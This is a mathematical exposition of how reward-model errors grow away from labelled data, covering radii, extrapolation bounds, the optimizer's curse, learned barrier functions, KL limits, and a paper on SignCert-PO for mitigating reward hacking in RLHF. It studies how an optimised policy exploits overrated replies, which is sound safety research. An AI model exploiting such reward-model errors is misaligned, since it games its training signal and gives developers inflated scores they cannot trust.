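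Real data are rarely uniform. Labelled replies mostly come from a policy's ordinary output, so replies of unusual length or style are scarce, and the density falls towards the edge. *Random coverage of a manifold with boundary*, by Penrose and Yang (2026), gives the limit of nV/log n for uneven densities. The limit is the larger of 1/f₀ and (2 − 2/d)/f₁, where f₀ is the lowest density anywhere in the region and f₁ is the lowest on its boundary. Suppose the density is close to 1 in most of a three-dimensional region but drops to 0.1 at the boundary. The limit is then 13.3, compared with 1.33 for uniform data, and the covering radius is 2.15 times as large.

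If the density falls to zero at the edge, the gap shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. For data on the interval from 0 to 1 with density 2x, a point lands within r of 0 with probability r², so with 1,000 points the median distance from 0 to the nearest one is 0.026. With uniform data it would be 0.0007, about 38 times smaller. Reznikov and Saff show that if every small ball of radius r has probability at least Φ(r), the expected covering radius of n points is at most a constant times the radius at which Φ equals a multiple of log n/n. For a density that falls linearly to zero at the boundary in d dimensions, Φ(r) is proportional to r^(d+1), so the bound shrinks like (log n/n)^(1/(d+1)), the rate for uniform data in d+1 dimensions.

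These gaps occur because data are sparse near the edge. Reznikov and Saff also study a density on the interval from −1 to 1 that rises steeply towards both ends. The expected gaps at the ends are of order 1/n², far smaller than the gaps of order log n/n in the middle. A developer who can choose which replies to label could therefore shrink the boundary gaps by labelling more replies near the edge.

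The largest distance from a held-out point to the data can understate the covering radius, because the held-out sample may miss the places farthest from the data. Higgs, Penrose and Yang (2025), in *Covering one point process with another*, draw two random samples from the same region, treat the first as data, and study the largest distance from a point in the second to its nearest neighbour in the first. In three or more dimensions, the second-sample point farthest from the data is likely to be near the boundary. For 1,000 data points and 1,000 held-out points in the three-dimensional ball, their formula gives a median largest distance of roughly 0.13, compared with about 0.16 for the covering radius. Using the held-out distance as b would therefore make the error bound too small. The comparison is approximate, because such formulas can be inaccurate even for large samples. In simulations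 on discs and squares, Higgs and colleagues found that the simple limit fitted poorly until they added a correction term.

### Errors outside the data

Two inputs at the same distance from the data can carry very different risks, depending on whether the data surround them. Suppose the true reward of an answer is r(x) = 1.5x − x²/2, where x is some feature such as length. A linear reward model that matches the true reward at x = 0 and x = 1 gives the score r̂(x) = x. Its error is

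r̂(x) − r(x) = x(x − 1)/2.

At x = 0.5 the model's score is too low by 0.125, its largest error between the data points. At x = 1.5, which is also 0.5 from the nearest data point, the score is too high by 0.375. At x = 2 it is too high by 1, since the score is 2 and the true reward has fallen back to 1. The average absolute error between the data points is 0.083, a twelfth of the error at x = 2.

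The error also changes sign at the edge of the data. A true reward with diminishing returns curves downward, so a linear model that matches it at two points is too low between them and too high outside them. An optimiser that follows the model's score therefore moves from answers scored too low to answers scored too high.

No function that bends as gently as this one can have a larger error. Cao, Wen and Yuan (2022) prove this kind of result in *Some Sharp Error Bounds for Multivariate Linear Interpolation and Extrapolation*. They assume the function's gradient changes at a rate of at most M, which limits how sharply the function bends (M = 1 in the example). In d dimensions, a linear model can match the function exactly at d + 1 data points yᵢ if the points don't all lie in one lower-dimensional plane. Any input x is then a weighted sum of the data points, with weights ℓᵢ that sum to 1.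 The weights are all non-negative exactly when x lies in the convex hull of the data points, the smallest convex set that contains them.

Inside the hull, the largest possible error is

(M/2) × Σᵢ ℓᵢ‖yᵢ − x‖²,

which is M/2 times a weighted average of the squared distances to the data. Outside the hull some weights are negative. If only one weight is positive, and it belongs to y₁, the largest possible error is

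(M/2) × (‖x − y₁‖² + Σ |ℓᵢ|‖yᵢ − y₁‖²),

where the sum runs over the points with negative weights. For data at 0 and 1, the first formula gives M/8 at the midpoint. At x = 2 the weights are 2 for the point 1 and −1 for the point 0, so the second formula gives (M/2) × (1 + 1) = M. The possible error is eight times as large.

Both bounds are sharp, meaning some function with the assumed M reaches them. For other positions outside the hull, Cao and colleagues give a general bound that is valid but may not be the smallest possible.

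The ratio is smaller in higher dimensions but stays above 4. *Complexity Analysis of the Regular Simplicial Search Method*, by Cao, Hu and Wang (2025), considers d + 1 data points, all the same distance δ from their centre and equally far from one another. The sharp bound is Mδ²/2 at the centre and (2 + 2/d)Mδ² at the mirror image of one data point on the far side of the others. Their ratio is 4(d + 1)/d, which is 8 for d = 1, 4.4 for d = 10 and close to 4 for d = 1000.

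Developers fit a reward model's linear head to many noisy comparisons, so it seldom matches any true reward exactly and these constants don't apply to it. As in the earlier answer-length example, though, a Lipschitz constant measured between the data points may be too small outside them. A corner of a cube always lies outside the convex hull of random data from the cube, so the model has to extrapolate in the places with the widest gaps.

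### The optimiser chooses the bad inputs

A simple case shows how strongly an optimiser favours overrated inputs. Consider a linear true reward r(x) = w·x on a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, and a reward model that has learned the weights w + v. The error is v·x. Since a linear function keeps increasing in the direction of its weights, the model's highest score always lies on the surface of the ball, at the point (w + v)/‖w + v‖. The error there is

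(v·w + ‖v‖²)/‖w + v‖.

This is positive unless v points strongly against w. Suppose w and v both have length 1 and are perpendicular, which is nearly true of any two random directions in 100 dimensions. The chosen point has a score of 1.41 but a true reward of 0.71, so the error is 0.71, half the score. The best point in the ball has a true reward of 1.

Uniform samples from the same ball make the learned reward look far more accurate. Their errors average zero, with a root mean square of 1/√102, or about 0.1. Most of these samples lie close to the surface, because most of a ball's volume is there in 100 dimensions. So the developer would have checked the edge of the region thoroughly and still found typical errors of about 0.1. The chance that a random point on the surface has an error as large as the chosen point's is less than one in a trillion. The worst-case bound is a much better guide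 here, because the error is zero at the centre and has L = 1, so it can't exceed 1 anywhere in the ball.

In a trusted set made of balls around data points, a linear score likewise peaks on the surface of one of the balls, where the distance to the data and hence the allowed error are greatest. The optimiser can also stop inside the region if the score has a peak there, but that peak may itself be an error, as with the cone. Suppose the true reward is constant and the score differs from it only by the centred cone. The expected error of the chosen input then depends heavily on how the input was chosen.

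| How the optimiser chooses an input | Expected error |
|---|---|
| One uniform draw | 0.0001 |
| Highest score among 1,000 draws | 0.07 |
| Highest score among 60,000 draws | 0.21 |
| Gradient ascent from 1,000 random starts, keeping the highest score | 0.46 |

Gradient ascent finds the largest error because it needs only one start inside the cone, from which it can climb to the peak. With 1,000 starts, the probability that at least one lands in the cone is 92 per cent. A test set of 1,000 inputs probably also contains a few from the cone, but testing measures only the small errors at those inputs and doesn't search for the peak. This is one way a learned reward function can have low error on the data without giving low regret.

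#### Selection from noisy scores

Selection inflates scores even if the model has no systematic flaw. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to explain this for costs to minimise, and a similar argument applies to rewards. If every candidate's score is correct on average, the expected highest score is at least the true reward of the best candidate, and so at least that of whichever candidate wins. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, or at best correct. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

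*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect when a language model repeatedly proposes changes and keeps the one that tests best. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² the share of a candidate's measured advantage that is real on average, and κ the expected lead of the best of K candidates, in units of σ. If the measurements have no systematic error, the winner's gain is overstated by

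(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

For 100 candidates with normally distributed measurements, κ is about 2.5. If half of the measured advantage is real, the winner looks better than it is by about 1.25 standard deviations.

Accepting only apparent improvements has a similar effect, even with a single candidate. Suppose a change lowers the true reward by 1, and the measurement adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rule accepts the change only when the noise exceeds 1, so the average error among accepted changes is 1.53.

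Fresh data can correct errors that come from noise, but not errors that come from a model whose form is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example about choosing a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The best level is t₀, with outcome y_max. The fitted model recommends a different level and predicts an outcome of (1 + t₀)/2 × y_max for it, but the real outcome is zero. With t₀ = 0.9, the predicted outcome is 95 per cent of the best possible one. This happens even though the data come from random assignment, the model is accurate and calibrated on average, and the analyst uses separate samples for fitting and evaluation. The prediction fails because the model is much less accurate at the recommended level than on the data.

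### The case for average smoothness

Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich (2020) make a reasonable argument against worrying about the worst case at all. In *Functions with average smoothness*, they call the Lipschitz constant "overly pessimistic", since one pair of inputs can make it arbitrarily large even if the function is almost constant elsewhere. They define the slope at an input x as the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| divided by the distance from x to x′, over all other inputs x′. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these slopes, and the average slope is their mean when x is drawn from the data distribution.

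The narrow spike from the discussion of sampled slopes has height 0.5 and slope 50 on 2 per cent of the interval from 0 to 1. For uniform data its average slope is about 4.9, roughly a tenth of the maximum. Most of that average comes from inputs outside the spike, because the slope between the peak and an input at distance D from it is 0.5/D.

Even a reward with a jump can be smooth on average in a slightly weaker sense. For example, a reward that is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it, like the all-or-nothing reward for proofs, has slope 1/|x − 0.5| at x, so its Lipschitz constant and its ordinary average slope are both infinite. Ashlagi and colleagues also use a weak average, which is the largest value of t × (probability that the slope is at least t). Here that probability is 2/t for t of at least 2, so the weak average is 2.

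The smaller average slope is useful in learning theory. Learning a function with Lipschitz constant L to a fixed accuracy in d dimensions takes on the order of L^d examples. Ashlagi and colleagues prove guarantees that replace L with an average slope, without assumptions about the target function or the data distribution. They also give algorithms that fit functions that are smooth in this average sense. *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness* (Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski, 2023) improves the rates and extends the idea to the weaker Hölder condition.

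If a developer uses a reward model only to estimate the average quality of ordinary replies, the worst-case constant is stricter than necessary. The spike raises the average score by only 0.005, but with L = 50 the worst-case bound reaches 0.5 only 0.01 away from a perfectly scored data point, so the developer would have to distrust nearly every score. The average-case guarantee can still be weak in high dimensions. The bound in the 2020 paper contains a term that shrinks like n^(−1/(8d)), so in ten dimensions a thousand times as much data reduces that term by only 8 per cent.

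The argument assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the data. If the average slope is A, then for any t, a new input has a slope of at least A/t with probability at most t. With A = 2, at most 1 per cent of inputs have a slope of 200 or more. This limits how often ordinary sampling reaches steep regions, but an optimiser draws inputs from a different distribution, which depends on the model's errors. If the true reward is flat and the score matches it except at the spike, one random draw lands in the spike 2 per cent of the time, while the highest-scoring of 100 draws lands there 87 per cent of the time.

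Light optimisation preserves some of the average-case guarantee. Choosing the best of n draws makes any set of inputs at most n times as probable, because the chosen input has to be one of the n. The best of four draws therefore lands in the spike at most 8 per cent of the time. At n = 100 the cap is above 100 per cent, so it no longer limits anything. Gradient-based training has no such cap, since many small updates can concentrate a policy on replies it almost never produced at the start.

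## How margins turn checked points into guarantees

A developer may only need to know that the true reward stays above a threshold, such as the reward of a safe default reply, rather than how large the error is at every reply. If the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L and a labelled reply beats the threshold by a margin m, then every reply less than m/L away also beats it, because the reward can fall by at most L times the distance.

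Let f be any function with Lipschitz constant L on a region, let c be the threshold, and let b be the covering radius, so that every point of the region lies within b of a checked point. Suppose every checked point xᵢ satisfies f(xᵢ) ≥ c + L·b. For any x in the region, take the nearest checked point. Between the two, f can fall by at most L·b, so

f(x) ≥ f(xᵢ) − L·b ≥ c.

The threshold therefore holds everywhere in the region. The same argument with the signs reversed keeps a function below a threshold.

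Each checked point xᵢ by itself guarantees that f is at least c within a radius of (f(xᵢ) − c)/L. The proof needs only the Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius b around each checked point. It still works when the trusted set is made of separate balls, because each ball is convex.

### Barrier functions learned with margins

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, build margins into training. A control barrier function B gives every state of a machine a number, and the controller must keep the machine where B is at least 0. Suppose the state changes at rate F(x, u) when the machine is in state x and the controller applies u. Then B is valid on a region if every state there has some available control u with

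∇B(x)·F(x, u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which B changes. If α(B) = B, then B can shrink no faster than e^(−t), so it may approach zero but never crosses it.

Robey and colleagues assume that F is known and that an expert has demonstrated safe behaviour. They draw balls around the demonstrated states, call the union D, and surround D with a thin layer that they treat as unsafe even if it is harmless. Training then imposes a margin γ at each sample.

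| Samples | Constraint | What it proves if the margin is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated states well inside D | B ≥ γ_safe | B is at least 0 in the balls around them |
| Points in the surrounding layer | B ≤ −γ_unsafe | B is negative throughout the layer, so the machine stays inside D |
| All demonstrated states, with the expert's control | ∇B·F + α(B) ≥ γ_dyn | A suitable control exists everywhere in D |

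Each margin must be at least the spacing of its samples times the local Lipschitz constant of the constrained function. For the last row, the proof reuses the expert's control at nearby states. That control may not be the best one there, but the definition only requires one that works.

The margins can conflict when a safe sample and an unsafe sample are close together. B then has to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe over a short distance, which makes it steep, and a steep function needs larger margins. Robey and colleagues resolve this by removing the safe constraint at demonstrated states within (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L of the unsafe samples, which makes the protected set smaller.

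The first test is a two-dimensional system with demonstrations arranged in a ring. The safe samples have spacing 0.017 and margin 0.1, so B may have a slope of up to 6 near them. The unsafe samples have spacing 0.033 and margin 0.3, which allows a slope of 9. The tightest requirement is on the control condition, whose margin of 0.01 allows a slope of only 0.6. The learned function met all these limits at every sample. It protects a ring with about half the area of D.

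However, the check is slightly weaker than the theorem requires. Robey and colleagues used the gradient norm at each sample as the local Lipschitz constant, while the proof requires the largest gradient norm in the surrounding ball. In simulation, the controller brought the system back into the protected ring from starting points well outside D, which the theorem does not cover.

In the second test, which has a six-dimensional state, two aircraft must stay at least 0.5 apart. The demonstrations came from an existing controller in one version and from people playing a web-based simulator in the other. Robey and colleagues trained a small neural network, replacing the hard constraints with penalties for missing a margin, and chose the margins by grid search. The aircraft avoided each other from every starting position shown, including ones where the ordinary controller would have made them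 collide. But the paper reports no check of the theorem's conditions for this network, so these successful trials don't guarantee safety. Checking the conditions would be hard because the control condition contains the gradient of B, and sampling was the only general method the researchers knew for bounding how fast a network's gradient changes.

#### Paying for sensor error as well as spacing

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, drop the assumption that the controller knows the exact state and dynamics. It may have to infer a car's position from a camera image, for example. They assume known bounds on the errors of the dynamics model and the state estimate, and subtract allowances for both from the control condition. The margin at each demonstration must then be at least

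L_q · L_Y · (b + Δ) + T.

Here Δ is the largest error in the estimated state, L_Y bounds how fast the image changes with the state, and L_q bounds how fast the control condition changes with the image. T accounts for variation over time, since no finite set of demonstrations can sample every future moment. An estimation error of 0.1 therefore requires as much additional margin as an extra 0.1 of spacing between the data.

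In practice the method can fail to produce a proof. The algorithm accepts a function once the function meets the conditions "satisfactorily", and Lindemann and colleagues concede that "satisfaction of all constraints may in practice not be possible". A function that violates a condition at one sample may still control a car well, but the theorem does not apply to it. They also suggest estimating the spacing of the unsafe samples from either the largest or the average distance. The proof requires every point of the layer to be close to a sample, which an average cannot guarantee.

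Margins can use up a lot of data. To teach a simulated car to keep its lane, Lindemann and colleagues relabelled 40 per cent of the expert's safe states as unsafe, to serve as the boundary.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Training can give a barrier function larger margins because the designer is free to choose the function. The true reward depends on what people want, so its margins are whatever the labels reveal. If yᵢ is the observed true reward of reply xᵢ, and L is now the Lipschitz constant of the true reward, then

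r(x) ≥ the largest value over i of yᵢ − L × (distance from x to xᵢ).

This is McShane's lower function with rewards in place of errors. If a reference reply's reward is fixed at 0, a threshold of 0 means "at least as good as the reference".

If L = 3, the threshold is 0, and every reply in the region lies within 0.1 of a labelled reply, the required margin is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The last column of the table allows for labels that may be up to 0.1 too high.

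| Observed reward | Meets the margin of 0.3? | Certified radius | Certified radius with noise allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Yes | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 0.35 | Yes | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| 0.20 | No | 0.067 | 0.033 |

A label that misses the margin may leave only a small gap. Suppose the three replies lie on a line at positions 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and there is no noise. The reply at 0.2 certifies everything up to 0.317, and the one at 0.4 certifies everything from 0.333, which leaves a narrow gap between them. The lower bound in the middle of the gap, at 0.325, is −0.025. One more label there would close the gap if its value were at least 0.025.

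These bounds don't use the reward model, but evidence that its error varies slowly would tighten them. Suppose the model matches all three labels exactly, its error has Lipschitz constant 1, and it gives the reply at 0.325 a score of 0.26. The nearest label is 0.075 away, so the score is at most 0.075 too high. The true reward is therefore at least 0.185, and the reply now passes comfortably.

#### The allowance for noise

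If each label may exceed the true reward by up to η, the required margin rises from L·b to L·b + η. In the example, η = 0.1 raises the margin to 0.4, and only the label of 0.45 still meets it.

Like the allowance for noise in the checked errors, η has to cover all the labels at once with some chosen probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each reply is compared with the reference, keeping every overestimate below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1,900 votes per reply for three replies and about 12,000 per reply for a million. The votes needed per reply grow slowly, so the total grows mainly because there are more replies.

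### Growing a trusted set and planning inside it

Before acting, a robot's controller can only predict the next state with the learned model, a difficulty the reward bound doesn't account for. Knuth and colleagues therefore plan inside a smaller set than the one they trust.

The trusted set D is a union of balls of radius r around training points with small errors. By the basic error bound, the model's prediction is off by at most ε = L·r + e anywhere in D, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the error and e is the largest checked error. The planner uses only points at least ε inside D, so when the predicted next state is one of these points, the real next state is also in D.

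Checking this is easy when r is larger than ε. A point within r − ε of a training point has its whole ε-ball inside that training point's r-ball, so a search for the nearest neighbour settles the matter. The usable radius is

r − ε = (1 − L)·r − e,

which is positive only if L is below 1 and r exceeds e/(1 − L). With L = 0.5 and e = 0.05, a ball of radius 0.2 leaves a usable radius of 0.05, while a ball of radius 0.4 leaves 0.15. Enlarging the balls helps because the error bound grows only half as fast as the radius. In practice L can also rise as D expands into new territory, and the method fails if L reaches 1.

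Errors of size ε at every step could still add up. To prevent this, the planner accepts a step only if, under the learned model, some correction would return the robot to the plan in one step. The real robot then ends each step within ε of the plan, however long the plan is. Correcting in one step requires at least as many controls as state variables. The planner also rejects any plan that passes within ε of an obstacle.

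The proof has a small gap. D contains pairs of a state and a control, and the planner checks that each planned pair lies at least ε inside D. But the correction changes the control as well as the state, so the pair the robot executes can be more than ε from the planned one and may lie outside D. Shrinking D further to allow for the correction would fix this.

#### Trials against a planner without the checks

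Knuth and colleagues tested the method in simulation against a baseline, the same type of planner without the trusted-set and correction checks. They trained the baseline's model on more data, since none had to be set aside for estimating L. Both planners used feedback while following their plans.

| System | Runs | Guaranteed limit ε | Worst deviation from plan, with checks | Worst deviation, baseline |
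|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.21 |
| Quadrotor, six state variables | 100 | 0.134 | 0.008 (0.011 in the paper's text) | 153.26 |
| Robot arm, seven joints | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.265 |

The average deviations show the same pattern, with a smaller difference for the arm, 0.010 against 0.090. In separate trials with obstacles, the quadrotor had no collisions in 500 plans and the arm had none in 20, while example plans from the baseline collided. The arm's planner checked for obstacles at random configurations within ε of the plan, which can miss a collision. The arm's worst deviation in those trials was 0.107, close to the limit of 0.111.

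When the two-dimensional system followed its plans without feedback, the checks did not reduce its average deviation, which was 12.8 with the checks and 10.4 for the baseline. Small errors carried the system to the edge of the trusted set D and then out of it.

No run exceeded its limit. Valid Lipschitz constants would produce this result, but constants that were somewhat too low could have produced it too if no run happened to reach a bad region. Unlike the robot, a text generator can measure a finished reply's distance from the data before releasing it, so it doesn't need the extra shrinkage.

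### Margins in reward-model training: SignCert-PO

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a margin argument to the training of language models, but they hold the reply fixed and vary the reward model. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of replies to each prompt. The advantage A of a reply is its score minus the group's average score. The update makes a reply more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error in the sign of A pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

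The reward model has a linear head, so the score is w·h plus a constant, where h is the reply's feature vector. With h̄ for the average feature vector of the group, the advantage is A = w·(h − h̄). Changing the head's weights by a vector v changes the advantage by v·(h − h̄), which is at most the length of v times ‖h − h̄‖. The sign is therefore safe as long as the change in the weights is shorter than

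Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

This has the same form as the certified radius of a labelled reply. The margin is |A|, the threshold is zero, and ‖h − h̄‖ is the Lipschitz constant of the advantage as a function of the head's weights.

The method, SignCert-PO, assumes that the weights may be wrong by up to a distance ε (a different quantity from the error bound above) and replaces each advantage with its worst case, which is the advantage multiplied by 1 − ε/Δ. With ε = 0.2, a reply with Δ = 0.6 keeps two thirds of its advantage, while the advantage of a reply with Δ = 0.1 is multiplied by −1, which reverses the update. Ono and colleagues choose ε in each batch so that a set fraction of the replies, between 10 and 50 per cent, have Δ below ε, and they keep the negative factors.

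This can reverse the order of two nearly average replies, so that training favors the one the model scored slightly lower. If ‖h − h̄‖ = 2 and ε = 0.2, an advantage of 0.01 becomes −0.39 and an advantage of −0.01 becomes 0.39.

#### What the radius certifies

SignCert-PO certifies that the sign of an advantage stays the same under small changes to the reward head, but not that the sign is correct. If the head gives a large weight to a feature that people dislike, a reply full of that feature has a robust advantage with the wrong sign.

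SignCert-PO has no equivalent of distance from the data, because its radius Δ depends on the direction in which a reply's features differ from the group average but not on how far they differ. Since A is the dot product of w and h − h̄, Δ equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If an optimiser moves a reply's features ten times further from the group average in the same direction, the advantage A grows tenfold and the radius stays the same.

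The method works best against exploits of features to which the head gives little weight. Ono and colleagues illustrate it on a toy problem of this kind. The learned head gives weight 1 to the useful features and 0.4 to the harmful ones, so actions that rely on the harmful features have high scores but small radii. If the head had given the harmful features a weight of 1, those actions could not have been identified by their radii.

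The certificate is also limited to changes to the head. Ono and colleagues prove that Δ is never smaller than the corresponding first-order radius for changes to all of the model's weights, so a smaller change spread over the whole network might flip the sign. In their tests, though, Δ had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole model, and replies with larger radii agreed more often with a gold reward model.

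#### Win rates

The experiments use the gold-reward design. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the gold model scores the policy's reply above a reference reply. The TL;DR task is to summarise Reddit posts, and AlpacaFarm consists of general instructions. Pythia and Qwen2.5 are families of open language models.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
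|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO (no reweighting) | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO (penalises disagreement among three reward models) | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO (discourages replies outside the original policy's range) | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO (uses a pessimistic reward) | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
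| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO has the highest win rate in five of the six settings. The lead is clear for Pythia 1B and for the smaller Qwen model on AlpacaFarm. For the two 3B models, the lead is within the variation between training runs. On TL;DR with Qwen 1.5B, SignCert-PO does no better than Dr.GRPO.

Much of SignCert-PO's gain for Pythia 1B comes from avoiding a late collapse. Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8 per cent during training before falling to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1. The size of the advantage also matters more than the feature geometry, since a variant that weights replies by |A| alone reached 54.3 per cent. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, because its gold reward also collapsed when the penalty was very small.

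Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. For Pythia 1B, raising ε so that 40 per cent of replies fall below it, instead of 10 per cent, lifts the win rate from 20.3 per cent, which is no better than Dr.GRPO's, to 60.0 per cent. A separate judge from another model family ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on one particular gold model.

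Ono and colleagues say that SignCert-PO does not hurt when the reward model is already reliable. But at the largest data size, about 2.3 million comparisons, Dr.GRPO reached 64 per cent, while SignCert-PO reached between 43 and 56 per cent depending on its setting. They attribute the general decline at that size to a reward model that had overfitted its data, and in that case a robust sign can easily be wrong.

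### The price in checked points

A certificate over a region of replies needs far more labels than these experiments suggest, because the number of points needed again grows exponentially with the dimension d. In the earlier example, L = 3 and the margin is 0.3, so b is 0.1. The table gives the number of labels for a cube with sides of length 1. The lower figure is the number of balls of radius 0.1 whose volumes add up to that of the cube, and the higher one is the size of a simple grid that covers it.

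| Dimensions | At least | Enough with a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 64 |
| 6 | 190,000 | 4.8 million |
| 10 | 3.9 billion | 1.1 trillion |

Doubling every margin would divide these numbers by roughly 2^d, but the true reward may not have margins that large. For example, if no reply exceeds the threshold by more than 1 and L = 3, a label can't certify anything more than 1/3 away from its reply.

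Robey and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by covering only the states that an expert visits, and a developer could likewise cover only the kinds of reply that a policy should produce. The guarantee would then hold only while the optimiser stays within those kinds of reply. Robey and colleagues also suggest that future work could guarantee safety for typical behaviour instead of covering the whole region. That would also need fewer samples, but an optimiser is likely to move towards atypical replies.

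A small Lipschitz constant helps more than extra data. The quadrotor's model had nine million training points in twelve dimensions, six for the state and six for the controls. By the same volume argument, some state-control pairs in the sampled range must be at least 0.32 from the nearest data point. The error bound was still only 0.134 because the error's estimated Lipschitz constant was about 0.22.

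#### If L is too low

Suppose the developer in the example assumes L = 3 but the true reward has a constant of 5. The label of 0.35 exceeds the required margin of 0.3, yet a reply 0.1 away could have a true reward of 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15. In general, when a label only just passes, the true reward of a nearby reply can fall short by up to b times the amount by which L is too low. Denser labels reduce b and so limit the shortfall, unless the true reward drops sharply. With a true constant of 50, for example, the same reply could have a reward as low as −4.65.

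Underestimating L can lead to growing errors when the planner relies on the bound to stay inside the trusted set. In the earlier case, r = 0.4 and e = 0.05. If L is estimated as 0.5, the bound on the prediction error is 0.25, so the planner stays at least that far from the edge of the set. If L is really 0.8, the error can reach 0.37, and the robot may leave the set. No bound applies outside it, so the next error can be larger still.

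Assuming a larger L guards against this but requires more labels. Using 6 instead of 3 halves the spacing that a given margin allows, which takes about 64 times as many labels in six dimensions. A developer with a fixed labelling budget is therefore under pressure to assume a small L, and slopes sampled from the data can't establish that it is large enough.

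## From inputs to policies: what a KL limit does and does not bound

An error bound over a trusted set applies to individual replies, while training produces a policy, which assigns a probability to every reply. If the policy produces only replies from the trusted set, the bound also applies to its average error, which is its average score minus its average true reward. So if no error in the set exceeds ε, the policy's average score is within ε of its average true reward. Among policies that stay in the set, the one with the highest average score then has an average true reward at most 2ε below that of the best policy, by the same argument as for single replies.

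A developer could keep the policy inside the set by discarding every reply outside it. Developers usually limit or penalise the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy instead, but this doesn't keep the policy inside the set if the reference policy ever leaves it.

### How much probability can leave the set

Let q be the probability that the reference policy writes a reply outside the trusted set, and p the same probability for the new policy. Sorting replies into just two groups, inside and outside, can only lower the divergence between the policies, so

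KL ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The part of the right side that depends only on p, which is p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), is never below −log 2. The term −(1 − p) log(1 − q) is never negative, so we can drop it. This leaves KL ≥ p log(1/q) − log 2, or

p ≤ (KL + log 2)/log(1/q).

| Reference policy's probability outside the set | Limit on p at KL = 1 nat | Limit on p at KL = 10 nats |
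|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 25% | No limit |
| One in a million | 12% | 77% |
| 10⁻¹² | 6% | 39% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.7% | 5% |

The limit falls slowly as q shrinks because it depends on q only through its logarithm. Making outside replies a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², only halves the limit.

Policies can come close to these limits. If a policy multiplies the probability of every reply outside the set by one factor and that of every reply inside it by another, its divergence equals the right side of the first inequality. With q at one in a million, such a policy can put 9.5 per cent of its probability outside the set at 1 nat, and 76 per cent at 10 nats. Ten nats is not an extreme budget, since it averages 0.05 nats per token over a 200-token reply. To guarantee that p stays below 1 per cent at 10 nats, q would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

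Suppose errors are at most 0.2 inside the set and at most 4 outside it. The average error can then reach 0.66 if 12 per cent of replies are outside the set, and 3.1 if 77 per cent are.

Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. At that divergence, the formula allows p to reach 48 per cent when q is one in a million. But best-of-1,000 sampling makes replies outside the set at most 1,000 times as probable, so it leaves the set at most 0.1 per cent of the time. The KL divergence alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a policy leaves the set this rarely or nearly half the time.

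#### Averages over prompts

The leakage formula still holds when the KL divergence, p and q are all averages over prompts, but all of the allowed divergence can then be concentrated on a few prompts. With an average limit of 1 nat, a policy can have a divergence of 10 nats on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest. On that tenth, up to 76 per cent of its replies can fall outside the set.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, has a similar gap between theory and practice. Its theory guarantees improvement by limiting the largest KL divergence at any state. Enforcing that limit would require a separate constraint for every state, so the algorithm limits the average KL divergence over visited states instead. For a language model, each state is the prompt plus the text so far.

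### A bound on average error that grows with the square root of KL

A KL limit controls the average error better if the error function has a known Lipschitz constant L. The reference policy's distribution can be turned into the new policy's by moving probability from some replies to others, and the Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance that the probability has to travel. Moving probability a distance t changes the error by at most L·t per unit of probability, so the average error changes by at most L·W.

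The remaining step is to bound W by the KL divergence, which requires light tails. Take any function f with Lipschitz constant 1, and let m be its average under the reference policy. The condition is that, for some fixed σ and every number a,

average of exp(a(f − m)) under the reference policy ≤ exp(a²σ²/2).

Functions that satisfy this are called sub-Gaussian, because large values are no more common than in a normal distribution of standard deviation σ. A standard inequality states that the new policy's average of any function g is at most KL plus the logarithm of the reference policy's average of exp(g). Setting g = a(f − m) gives

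a × (change in the average of f) ≤ KL + a²σ²/2.

The best choice of a is √(2·KL)/σ, and the change is then at most σ√(2·KL). This holds for every f with Lipschitz constant 1, so W is also at most σ√(2·KL). Therefore

change in average error ≤ L·W ≤ L·σ·√(2·KL).

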